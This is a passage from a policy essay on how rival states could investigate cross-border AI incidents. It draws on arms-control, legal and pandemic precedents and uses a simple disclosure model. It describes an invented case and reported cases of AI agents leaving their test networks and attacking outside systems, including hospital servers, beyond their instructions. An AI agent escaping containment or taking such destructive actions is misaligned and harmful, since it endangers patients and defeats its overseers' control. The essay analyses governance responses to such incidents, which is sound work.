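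They would also need a fixed publication date, or one government could delay the report indefinitely by commenting on drafts. A rushed report could be wrong, so the commission could publish only what it had established by that date and add to it later. It should also keep working exploit code out of the public version, since other hospitals may have the same flaw.

### An invented incident

The following incident and all its figures are invented. States A and B are rivals that have signed a protocol with the rules described above.

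At three o'clock on a Monday morning, an agent running in State A wipes the settings of a server that 14 hospitals in State B share. Doctors lose access to patient records, and ambulances go to other hospitals. By seven, State B's emergency response team has found hundreds of commands, all from one address in State A. Each command was adjusted in response to the previous error message, which suggests that an AI agent sent them.

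At eight, State B's duty officer sends a form with the address, the period, a short extract from the logs and a hash of the rest. State A has one hour to acknowledge receipt and four to order companies to preserve their records, but it doesn't have to admit anything. The cloud company that owns the machine copies the machine's memory and disconnects it. State B's engineers also copy the hospital servers before rebuilding them, which keeps two hospitals closed for an extra six hours and makes their directors furious.

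Xiyue suggests a different order, in which the laboratory spends six hours securing evidence, outsiders check its account by hour 24, and officials decide on a response by hour 48. That response may include warning foreign counterparts. A technical channel for exchanging limited evidence with them opens on the third day, before any public attribution. That schedule suits a laboratory that notices its own problem, but here the victim noticed first, and 14 hospitals could not wait until the second day for a call.

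In its first answer, due after 48 hours, State A reports that the account belongs to a developer testing a model's hacking skills, that the test network was probably misconfigured, and that it does not yet know what the agent's instructions were. By then, a minister in State B has said on television that the incident was an act of war. State A's foreign ministry responds that the protocol does not cover a private company's mistake, but the referee rejects this argument on day 4.

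The five commissioners meet on day 5, and the developer's transcripts arrive on day 7. The transcripts match the roots lodged before the attack. But they account for only 5,800 of the 9,400 commands in the hospital logs (62%), because the developer searched for the hospital server by name. The commission asks for every transcript from the test. The second delivery, on day 13, accounts for 9,100 commands (97%).

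State B then asks for the developer's internal alerts from the previous month, and State A objects. The referee reads them and rules on day 17 that two are relevant. Nine days before the attack, staff had seen an agent probing outside addresses and had let the test continue. State A also refuses to let State B's engineers type questions into the model, but it offers to conduct sealed reruns while they watch. The agent leaves its test network in 14 of 200 reruns, or 7%.

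Both governments receive a draft on day 30 and have ten days to comment. State B's commissioner thinks the two alerts show that the developer was reckless. The three outsiders consider this a judgement about blame, so she publishes it as a separate opinion. State A asks the commission to delete the alerts, but the commission removes only the employees' names.

The report, published on day 45, finds that one version of the model did the damage, that its instructions did not mention hospitals, and that it got out through a misconfigured gateway. The commissioners find no instruction from a government account, but they cannot rule out one given outside the lodged records.

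METR and Redwood published their report on Hugging Face 44 days after the attack ended, which is almost the same length as the invented commission's timetable. It took seven days to discover whose agents were responsible and nine more to agree terms, which left 28 days for the inquiry. The invented commission gets its first transcripts after a week and has 38 days to work on them, because the two states agreed in advance who could see what.

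It would need those extra days because, unlike METR and Redwood, it would have to translate transcripts, wait for a referee and negotiate with a government that had just been accused of war. Air accident investigators work more slowly, with a preliminary report after 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. Forty-five days is therefore ambitious for a complete explanation, but it seems long enough for a first public account of which system acted, when and through which machines.

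The schedule also depends heavily on how quickly someone notices the incident. State B knew within hours because ambulances had nowhere to take patients. If the agent had quietly copied patient records instead, State B might not have known for 84 days, which is how long it took Australia to hear about the Medicare portal. The request to preserve evidence would then have reached State A perhaps long after the transcripts had expired.

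## Which promises a state would keep

In the invented incident, State A handed over its transcripts, let a referee read its internal alerts and ran the model 200 times in front of foreign engineers. A real government might refuse to do any of this, even if it had signed a protocol. When two states negotiate the rules, neither knows whether it will be asking for records or holding them, so both have some reason to agree to generous disclosure. After an incident, the responding state knows that it holds the records. It knows, or will soon find out, whether its people are guilty, and it can see which secrets are in the files the other state wants.

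### Why an innocent state might refuse

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let S be the cost of the secrets a state would reveal by opening its records, and L its loss if others blame it for the incident. Let q be the chance that they blame it if it refuses, and g the chance that they blame it if it opens. On average, refusing costs qL and opening costs S + gL. The state opens its records if that is the cheaper choice, which means

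S < (q − g)L

Suppose L is 100 and q is 0.6. For an innocent state, g might be 0.1, since investigators can misread even honest records. The innocent state then opens if S is below 50. For a guilty state, g might be 0.9, which makes the right-hand side −30. The secrecy cost S can't be negative, so the guilty state never opens.

If S is 20, only a guilty state would refuse, so other governments can infer guilt from a refusal. If S is 70, an innocent state would refuse too, so other governments cannot tell from a refusal whether the state is guilty.

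The chance of blame also depends on what other governments expect. Suppose they initially think guilt and innocence are equally likely, and let q be the probability they assign to guilt after a refusal. If they expect every state to refuse, they learn nothing from a refusal, so q stays at 0.5 and an innocent state opens only if S is below 40. If they expect every innocent state to open, they take a refusal as proof of guilt, so q is 1 and the limit on S rises to 90. An innocent state with secrets worth 60 would refuse in the first case and open in the second, so the other governments' expectation would prove correct in both.

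A protocol could therefore help just by making openness normal. It could also lower S, for example by limiting which transcripts the visitors read and who may keep copies. If that cut S from 70 to 40, the innocent state would open even with q at 0.6. Or the protocol could raise q by listing the records each state must produce and having the referee publish any refusal. If q rose to 0.85, the limit would rise to 75, and an innocent state with secrets worth 70 would open. Lodged hashes would help by making honest records easier to believe, which lowers g.

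Negotiators should try to lower S before raising q. Raising q hurts an innocent state with secrets worth 90. It would still refuse to open, but would be blamed 85% of the time instead of 60%. The guilty state also still refuses at q = 0.85, since the right-hand side of its condition for opening is −5.

The model assumes that the state knows whether it is guilty, but OpenAI did not know for a week. A government that sees a 20% chance that its own people are guilty would put g at 0.26 (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). With q at 0.6, it would open only if S were below 34. It would rather finish its own investigation first, and some records may have expired by then.

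### Inspectors who might be spies

S is hard to lower if the inspectors' government could use what they learn to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, where one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it. The monitoring must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but it can't reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two states cannot reach a deal.

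They also show that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the arming state could allow enough monitoring for the other to be sure of catching any violation. The obstacle is that the monitoring state can't credibly promise not to exploit what it sees.

Their clearest example is Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The disputes were mostly about Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons. In the model above, S was high enough that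 Iraq obstructed inspectors as if it still had weapons to hide.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had been safe for the regime, Iraq would have opened up to them and the war would not have happened. Their explanation of why Saddam refused to open up is persuasive, but it is hard to be sure that safe inspections would have prevented the war, since the United States was trying to overthrow him anyway.

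The American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles went better. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, negotiators settled on much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

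An inquiry into one AI incident needs less transparency than either of these cases because its question is much narrower, but that transparency may pose a greater danger to security. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and look nothing like civilian ships. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. A transcript showing that the American government did not order the attack would also show how an American model finds and exploits an unpatched server.

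The risk an inspection poses to a state depends on what else is stored at the site. Coe and Vaynman contrast a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites, which has little to lose from inspections, with one where the military runs the sites and the government keeps much of its activity secret. By that standard, a commercial test in Virginia would suit an inquiry fairly well and a military laboratory very poorly. Beijing might also find it harder than Washington to admit foreigners, because China's state-secrets law covers so much. However, the United States has stronger models to protect, so it's not obvious which government would resist more.

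A developer could reduce the danger by keeping government work on separate machines with separate logs. Investigators could then read the commercial logs without coming across military projects. But they couldn't rule out a government operation run from the machines they were not allowed to see.

Officials may also exaggerate the danger of disclosure. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, which helped them accept the missile treaty. AI companies and agencies have similar reasons to call embarrassing records sensitive. For example, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a security alert. A record of that decision would embarrass the company without helping anyone build a better model. Political leaders would need someone outside the responsible agency or company to check what a record would reveal.

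### Evidence in a vault

A neutral body might persuade a state to share evidence that it would never give directly to a rival. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* examines states that have evidence about whether someone broke an international rule. Disclosing it could incriminate a violator or clear the state itself, but others may then exploit what it reveals. A spy's target may change phones, for example, or a competitor may undercut a company whose costs have become public.

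Two trade disputes closely resemble the AI problem. In 1998, Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising its aircraft industry. Canada withheld much of the information that could have helped clear it, which made it look guiltier. In a dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give the European Union details of its companies' costs, and outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting commercial secrets or hiding illegal support.

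Carnegie and Carson think that the compromise of removing the sensitive parts and publishing the rest usually fails. The removed details would often have settled the question, and other governments have little reason to trust a summary from a state with a stake in the answer. An American statement that the agent "received no improper instructions" would have both problems.

One proposal is for a few vetted staff at an international body to receive the evidence, check it and publish only their conclusions. The body would need secure storage and a reputation for unbiased technical work. There is some evidence that this approach helps. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and there were fewer undeclared nuclear facilities. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014)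 also considers sharing intelligence critical to verifying arms agreements, despite the risks to intelligence agencies and inspectors.

In the nuclear cases, a state typically hands over intelligence about someone else. In the Chengdu case, the United States would be handing over records about itself, so it would have more reason to leave something out. Storing the transcripts securely in the vault would not ensure that the United States had selected them honestly.

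Security would also be harder. Carnegie and Carson report that the bodies they studied rarely leaked, and that small specialised offices were safer than large ones. One official told them he expected a few states known for hacking to get into some of his organisation's systems, but he still found the systems useful because they kept almost everyone else out. Keeping everyone else out would not be enough here, because China and the United States are both very capable hackers and each would be the main threat to the other's files.

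A vault would therefore work best if it held very little. The three outsiders on the commission could read the most sensitive transcripts on the developer's premises and take away only their findings. But the Chinese commissioner would then have to trust colleagues who had seen evidence she hadn't seen. The 1905 commission's report was convincing partly because officers from both sides had heard the same witnesses. A reasonable rule might let her read everything about the hospital and leave the unrelated material to the outsiders.

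Chinese officials might want to use the vault too. If their intelligence services had intercepted an American order to attack the hospital, they could show the intercept to the outsiders rather than to an American, who might work out how they got it. But they could also withhold any intercept that pointed to an accident, and the outsiders would have no way of knowing.

### What a refusal proves

When a party withholds evidence, a court can draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as a reason to believe the accusation. Both sides withheld evidence in the International Court of Justice's first contested case. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 people died. British minesweepers found 22 mines there three weeks later.

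In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice found that nobody had proved who laid the mines. Britain suspected that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's help. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines loaded onto the ships, but the Court considered his evidence too weak for such a grave charge.

Britain also argued that Albania must at least have known about the mines. The Court held that a state's control of its territory does not prove that it knows what happens there and does not shift the burden of proof. But a state cannot evade a request for an explanation just by replying that it knows nothing. The Court recognised that the victim often cannot get direct proof from territory that another state controls, so it allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as the inferences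 left no room for reasonable doubt.

Albania's behaviour counted against it. It had kept a close watch on the channel and had fired at British cruisers that May. When Britain swept the mines, Albania protested about the British ships but not about the minefield. Greece immediately appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, but Albania did not.

The Court also sent experts to the Albanian coast, where they sailed a blacked-out motor ship past one of the lookout posts on a moonless night. Observers there heard it from 1,800 metres away and saw it at 570 metres. The experts estimated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and concluded that guards keeping a normal watch must have noticed it. By 11 votes to 5, the judges held Albania responsible for the explosions because it had known about the mines and given no warning.

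Judge Milovan Zoričić disagreed. He thought it hard to infer anything from the conduct of a new and inexperienced government, and nobody knew the weather on the night in question or even the date. His objection would be stronger in an AI case. OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs and still did not realise their agents had attacked Hugging Face, so an investigator who assumed they must have known would have been wrong.

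Britain withheld evidence as well. Albania said the warships had been on a hostile mission, and the Court asked to see their orders. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about them. The Court drew no conclusion from the refusal and relied on what the ships had done. It found that their guns had been in the normal position, that they had not fired even after striking the mines, and that their passage had not violated Albanian sovereignty. Britain later declassified the orders. Its lawyers had worried that the Court might read them as evidence of hostility, so the refusal had protected Britain's case as well as its naval secrets.

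The Court could defend treating the two states differently, because it had good independent evidence of how the ships behaved. Still, silence counted against a small state but not against a great power. Rival governments would be unlikely to leave that choice to a commission, so a protocol should settle in advance what follows from a refusal.

A modest rule would allow an adverse inference only if the protocol requires the record, the state has offered no adequate alternative, and other evidence supports the same conclusion. The inference should go no further than what the record would have shown. Suppose the United States will not produce transcripts from a named machine between 02:10 and 05:40, and the hospital's logs point to that machine. The commissioners could conclude that the agent ran there, but they should not conclude that an American agency ordered the attack, because the missing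 transcripts might contain an order, evidence of an accident or somebody else's secrets.

The judgment also shows the legal risk of seizing evidence. Britain had swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure them as evidence before anyone could remove them. The International Court of Justice unanimously held that this violated Albanian sovereignty, although it accepted Albania's failure to investigate as an extenuating circumstance. A court would probably also rule against China if it hacked the developer's servers to copy the transcripts, even if Washington had been slow to answer.

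A state may delay paying for decades even after a clear judgment against it. The International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 in December 1949, and the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

### An accident and a cover-up

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, but nobody died. Pakistan made the incident public the next day, and on 11 March India admitted it, blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and ordered an internal inquiry. Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry. India did not agree, and in August it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. Pakistan called the Indian inquiry inadequate and repeated its request.

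India had little to gain by accepting. The US State Department said it had seen no indication that the launch was anything but an accident, so India was unlikely to face much blame for a deliberate attack. If q was 0.15, g was 0.05 and L was 100, India would have opened only if S was below 10. S was surely higher, because a joint inquiry would have shown Pakistani officers how India maintains and launches missiles that it might one day use against them. India's quick admission had also removed much of the pressure to prove that the launch was an accident.

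Some of Pakistan's questions were more sensitive than others. It asked whether India keeps its missiles ready to fire during maintenance, which is a military secret. It also asked why India had not told Pakistan immediately, which India could have answered without revealing anything about the missile. If the two countries had agreed on a short list of questions beforehand, Pakistan might have received some answers even without a joint inquiry.

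The Soviet Union had much more to hide. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The leak was an accident, but an honest explanation would have exposed a biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union had promised by treaty not to have. For the Soviet government, g was close to 1 and S was very high.

In 1980, the United States asked the Soviet Union to explain an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk the year before, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988, Soviet doctors travelled to the United States and presented the same story in detail, and some American scientists found it plausible. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked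 in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory.

In the model, a guilty state refuses. The Soviet government instead offered witnesses and a selected account, which was more effective. An American or Chinese agency with something to hide could provide cooperative engineers and a few hundred innocent transcripts. Interviews and written answers are therefore worth much less if investigators cannot compare them with records that the state did not choose.

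Finding out what happened at Sverdlovsk also depended on old evidence. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes, which helped show that the victims had inhaled the spores. If a developer deleted its transcripts after a year, a later, more candid government would have nothing comparable to release. After a disputed incident, companies should keep the records until both governments agree to close the case, even if that takes decades.

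### Which promises are easiest to keep

The table ranks seven commitments from most to least credible. The order is a judgement based mainly on how much each commitment reveals and whether the state must act before it knows who is guilty.

| | Commitment | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preserving records | Reveals nothing to the rival, and is useful for domestic investigations |
| 2 | Naming contacts | Costs almost nothing, but the person named may not answer in a crisis |
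| 3 | Lodging hashes | Reveals only roughly how many records exist, but needs a new duty on companies |
| 4 | Answering set questions | Reveals only agreed facts, but the state may already know that the true answer is damaging |
| 5 | Interviews | An engineer may reveal more than the government intended, though the host can prepare her |
| 6 | Supervised model tests | Show a rival what the model can do, and may need an export licence |
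| 7 | Access to weights or military systems | Could cost more than any likely blame for the incident |

Preservation comes first because it seems an easier promise to keep than lodging hashes. A government can impose preservation for its own purposes and maintain it even when relations are bad, whereas lodging hashes means sending something to a rival every day, which politicians could stop as a protest. There is still a case for putting hashes first, because the other side would notice within a day if a developer failed to lodge one but might not discover for months that a company had deleted its transcripts. Contacts come second because the two governments have already agreed to open a channel, although the older hotlines went unanswered when they mattered most.

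The biggest drop in credibility comes after the third commitment. A state can carry out the first three routinely before any incident, when it has no guilt to conceal. It has to answer questions after an incident, when it may have a strong reason to lie. Set questions still rank above interviews because the government can clear the wording in advance and limit each answer to a fact. In an interview, an engineer might mention another project or a weakness in the company's network. The government could also coach the engineer or send someone who knows very little.

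Model tests rank lower because even an innocent developer reveals something in each one. They are still worth including in a protocol, as long as a government that refuses a test has to offer an alternative. In China, interviews might be harder to arrange than model tests, because an engineer could fear prosecution under the secrecy laws for an unplanned answer.

Both countries are least likely to keep a promise to give access to model weights or military systems. Coe and Vaynman describe the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as comprehensive in its monitoring of civilian sites, but it included no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. They argue that easy access to those bases would have helped the United States choose targets. The United States and China would probably either refuse to sign a protocol that required access to their military AI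 systems or sign it with no intention of complying.

The promises that states are most likely to keep are also the least informative. With the first three, the engineers in Chengdu would know that the transcripts existed, that nobody had altered them since the night of the attack, and whom to call, but not what was in the transcripts. The protocol would therefore have to get at least some governments past the fourth commitment. Judging by the model, it should start with incidents in which S is low. A commercial test that went wrong is a much better first case than anything involving an intelligence agency. If both governments answered honestly a few times, each would have more reason to expect an answer from an innocent state, and a later refusal would look more suspicious.

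Neither government could force the other to keep cooperating. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train AI. Finke expects reputation to be the signatories' main reason to comply, unless they could shut down each other's AI development. Finke also warns that states are more likely to break an agreement that takes away too much of their sovereignty. Both points seem to apply to a fact-finding protocol, which would open powerful states to scrutiny just when they felt most threatened.

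The protocol would probably need a withdrawal clause for the same reason, but a guilty state could use it to escape an inquiry. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving a treaty on computing limits. The same period would cover the 45-day timetable of the invented incident, so a government that announced its withdrawal on the first day would still have to give its answers. The clause should also require a government that has left to keep preserving records of any incident the other side reported before it left.

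## Whether technical findings stay apart from diplomacy

A government can usually escape an inquiry without withdrawing from the agreement behind it. After the Chengdu attack, Washington could stop taking calls because of a quarrel over Taiwan, or offer the transcripts only if Beijing lowered a tariff. Diplomats call this linkage, meaning that cooperation on one matter depends on conduct or concessions in another. Washington could also press for changes to awkward passages while the draft report was open to comment, or reject the final report.

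A rule that prevents one of these tactics may not prevent the others. A 48-hour deadline makes it obvious when a government fails to respond, but a government can respond on time and still haggle over which transcripts to include. It can also give investigators access to every record and then denounce their conclusions.

### Two agreements at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union protected one technical arrangement from most of their other disputes. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making close passes over an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Encounters like this led the two countries to sign the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It required ships to keep clear of each other and banned simulated attacks, and delegations from the two navies met every year to review recent encounters. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*,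 reports that the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships deployed to the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 put the agreement under more strain. The following April, the US Navy complained of eight incidents involving the Harlan County, a ship it had sent to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) credits a Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, with preventing the postponement. Cifrino argued that the Soviets could treat it as a breach and demand new terms, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow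 but skipped the more lavish social events. Their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) quotes the admiral commanding the US Pacific Fleet as saying that the harassment stopped.

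In 1985, the US defense secretary postponed the May review until November after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany. But the two navies were still holding the reviews in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

The closest US–China equivalent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which also provides for confidential annual talks. It had an early test on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered, as they had after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999. The two militaries did discuss the collision under the maritime agreement, but only after the crisis had ended, at a special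 meeting in Guam that September and again in Beijing in December.

The talks did not continue through every dispute. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, according to the South China Morning Post. The working group has continued to meet since, most recently in Honolulu in May 2026 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2026).

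The telephone link between the two militaries also went unused in 2022. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says that China suspended it. Elmgren and Koh write that China never formally suspended the link but left it dormant, and did the same after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. If they are right, a treaty clause forbidding suspension would have made no difference, because China could have complied without answering calls.

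### Why one lasted better than the other

Narrow scope and routine meetings cannot fully explain the difference, because the maritime agreement with China has both. Godek and Elmgren take that agreement as a model for an AI dialogue, and its record supports them if a long interruption is tolerable, as it probably is for an annual discussion of risks. But if an inquiry stopped for 20 months, many of the logs would expire before it resumed.

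Contact between the navies seems to have helped in the Soviet case. Captain Edward Melanson, a member of the American delegation, thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because it set the navy apart as the one service that dealt directly with its American counterpart. The navy therefore had its own reason to protect the talks. China's navy has had less freedom to do the same. China's leaders have repeatedly ordered the defence ministry to break off contacts, usually over Taiwan, according to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute.

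The same article suggests that the 1972 agreement carried more weight because its signatories acted for the two heads of government, whereas the Chinese agreement is only between defence ministries. This explanation seems weaker, because the Beijing–Washington hotline was meant for the leaders themselves and calls on it still went unanswered in two crises. The leaders' backing for the September AI channel is therefore not enough reason to expect it to work in a crisis.

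Equal exposure to risk explains more. American and Soviet ships sailed the same oceans, both governments wanted the freedom to do so, and either side could suffer the next collision. American and Chinese forces meet mostly near China, where the United States wants safer encounters and China wants fewer American ships and aircraft. Admiral Samuel Paparo has said that Beijing creates tense situations in the hope that American forces will leave. If so, a breakdown in the safety talks hurts Washington more than Beijing, so Beijing can cancel them in protest with little harm to itself.

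The United States and China are probably closer to equally exposed to AI incidents, since both have hospitals and power grids that an agent could reach. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly said in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that an alert system would require only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. But the best-documented escapes of 2026 all involved American companies' models. If that continues, the United States will mostly be answering China's questions and will have the stronger reason to let the channel lapse.

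The naval agreement also required less disclosure than a fact-finding protocol would. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the Americans at the first review in 1973, told his delegation to take no interest in Soviet secrets. The two navies could discuss an encounter without sharing secrets because both crews had usually seen it. After the Chengdu attack, the Chinese side would not have seen the transcripts, and could not take part as an equal until the other side gave it access to them.

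### The study in Wuhan

In the search for the origins of Covid-19, the parties bargained over access and wording after the outbreak had begun. Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020. In May, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), including China, asked its director-general to look for the source of the virus. The same month, China imposed duties of 80.5% on Australian barley. Officially, the duties came from an anti-dumping case opened in 2018, but in November the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of grievances that included the call for an inquiry. A state may therefore face trade penalties just for requesting an investigation.

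Two WHO experts spent about three weeks in China that summer settling the terms. Chinese scientists would do the first studies, foreign experts would build on that work without repeating it, and China would have a say in who those experts were. The foreign team reached Wuhan on 14 January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases, and spent the first two of its four weeks in quarantine. The authorities had closed the Huanan market, where many early patients had worked or shopped, on 1 January 2020, and the live animals were gone long before the team arrived.

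The joint team had 17 Chinese members, led by Liang Wannian, and 17 foreign members, led by Peter Ben Embarek, a WHO scientist. The foreign members asked for the raw records of 174 people who had fallen ill in December 2019, which would have let them check for themselves when each person's symptoms began and whether they had been to the market. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said they received only a summary.

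Liang later replied that the foreign experts had seen the data in Wuhan and that Chinese law prevented them from copying some of it. Peter Daszak, another foreign member, said the team had received important new data. These accounts may all be true, since viewing a database with its owners is different from having the records to analyse alone. Daszak became controversial because his organisation had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

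The team published its report on 30 March 2021 and called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". That August, Ben Embarek said in a Danish documentary that his Chinese counterparts had at first not wanted the report to mention a laboratory at all. He said they agreed to mention it shortly before the end of the visit, on condition that the report did not recommend any specific studies of that possibility. This is one participant's account, but it describes a kind of trade that joint texts invite, because each side can demand something in return for not blocking a sentence.

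On the day the report appeared, the WHO's director-general said the team had not examined the laboratory hypothesis thoroughly enough, and 14 governments, including the US government, complained about delays and missing data. In July 2021 China rejected a WHO plan for further work that included laboratory audits. Four years later, a WHO advisory group was still waiting for genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work done at the city's laboratories and their safety conditions.

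An agreement made before the pandemic could have saved several months by settling the terms, visas and members in advance. A team might then have begun looking for the source within weeks. The agreement could also have listed anonymised patient records among the evidence to be shared and let the visitors analyse them on Chinese premises, which would have met much of the privacy objection. If each member had been free to publish a separate opinion, the foreign experts could have recommended laboratory studies without Chinese consent.

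A pre-agreed protocol could not have made China comply. The International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007, already required China to notify the WHO of a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it and to keep sending detailed information. They gave the WHO no power to enter the country or take records without consent. China would have had the same incentive to refuse under stricter rules, at a time when the American president was publicly blaming it for the pandemic. Even the best terms of access would not have let investigators examine animals that nobody had sampled before the market closed.

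### A team that lost its mandate

In Syria, diplomats gave fact-finding and attribution to different bodies. From 2014, an OPCW fact-finding mission determined whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In August 2015, the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint UN–OPCW team to identify those responsible. By late 2016, the joint team had blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack. Russia disputed the findings against its Syrian ally but let the Council renew the team's mandate for a year.

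On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The joint team investigating the attack for the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was due to report on 26 October. Two days before that, Russia vetoed a renewal of the team's mandate, saying the UN Security Council should see the report before deciding. In the report, the team held the Syrian government responsible, partly because the chemistry of the sarin matched material from Syria's stockpile.

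Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town, which the investigators considered too dangerous, and had taken no samples at the airbase where the attack allegedly began. Russia proposed keeping the team on the condition that it investigate the case again, but the Council voted this down. Russia vetoed two more renewals on 16 and 17 November, and the mandate expired. Russia's criticism had some merit, because investigators who cannot visit the scene must rely on evidence others collected. But Russia also had an obvious reason to attack any report that blamed Syria.

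Other governments then moved the work to a body in which Russia had no veto. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, and the organisation formed an investigation team. Russia and China proposed a review of this new power in November and lost by 82 votes to 30. In April 2020 the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. Syria and Russia rejected that finding as well.

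A protocol between two countries could not be saved in the same way, because no other members could outvote the one that objected. The commission would need protection from the start, with a mandate that lasted until it had reported and enough money already in its account. China's position in November 2018 also suggests that it would want firm assurances that a fact-finding commission could not later gain the power to attribute responsibility.

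### When a fact names the culprit

The OPCW's fact-finding mission continued after the joint team closed. It had never formally accused anyone, so Russia had less reason to stop it. This is some evidence for leaving attribution out of a technical inquiry, but it is fairly weak because Russia also had no power within the OPCW to veto the mission's existence.

The mission's limited mandate did not keep it out of political trouble. In April 2018 a chlorine attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Douma, and two gas cylinders lay at the scene. Engineers had to determine whether the cylinders had fallen from the air or been placed by hand. Their answer would also point to the culprit, because only the Syrian government's side was flying helicopters there.

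In 2019 someone leaked an OPCW staff member's assessment that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand. The director-general explained that the assessment pointed towards attribution, which was outside the mission's mandate, and that he had sent it to the new investigation team. That was a defensible reading of the rules, but critics took it as proof that the OPCW had buried an inconvenient finding. In January 2023 the new team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

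Technical findings may be even harder to keep apart from diplomacy in AI incidents. A commission that identifies a model available from only one company also identifies the company. If the Chengdu transcript began with an order to disable the hospital's network, and the customer account belonged to an American defence contractor, readers would draw their own conclusion even if the commission did not. Leaving out the order or the account would defeat the purpose of the inquiry.

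Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). A technical finding could help give that assurance, but only by showing what the agent's instructions were and where they came from, which is close to attributing the incident.

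Separating technical findings from diplomacy cannot make them harmless, but it means the commission does not have to decide whether the contractor was acting for the American government or what that government owed China. Those questions require intelligence files and legal judgement, and trying to answer them would give the United States a better excuse to withhold the transcripts.

This arrangement suits accidents much better than attacks. When a company has made a mistake, its government benefits from a report that sets out the instructions and goes no further. That restraint does not help a government that ordered an attack if the report includes the order.

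### What might protect an inquiry

Elmgren and Koh would put an AI channel in civilian agencies because they expect military institutions to be especially sensitive to political shocks. The record only slightly supports this. When China retaliated for Pelosi's visit, it cancelled three sets of military talks, but it also suspended five kinds of civilian cooperation, including work on climate change, drugs and criminal cases. The US–Soviet agreement lasted even though two navies ran it. Civilian agencies may still be the better hosts because they deal with AI developers, but they need their own reason to maintain the channel.

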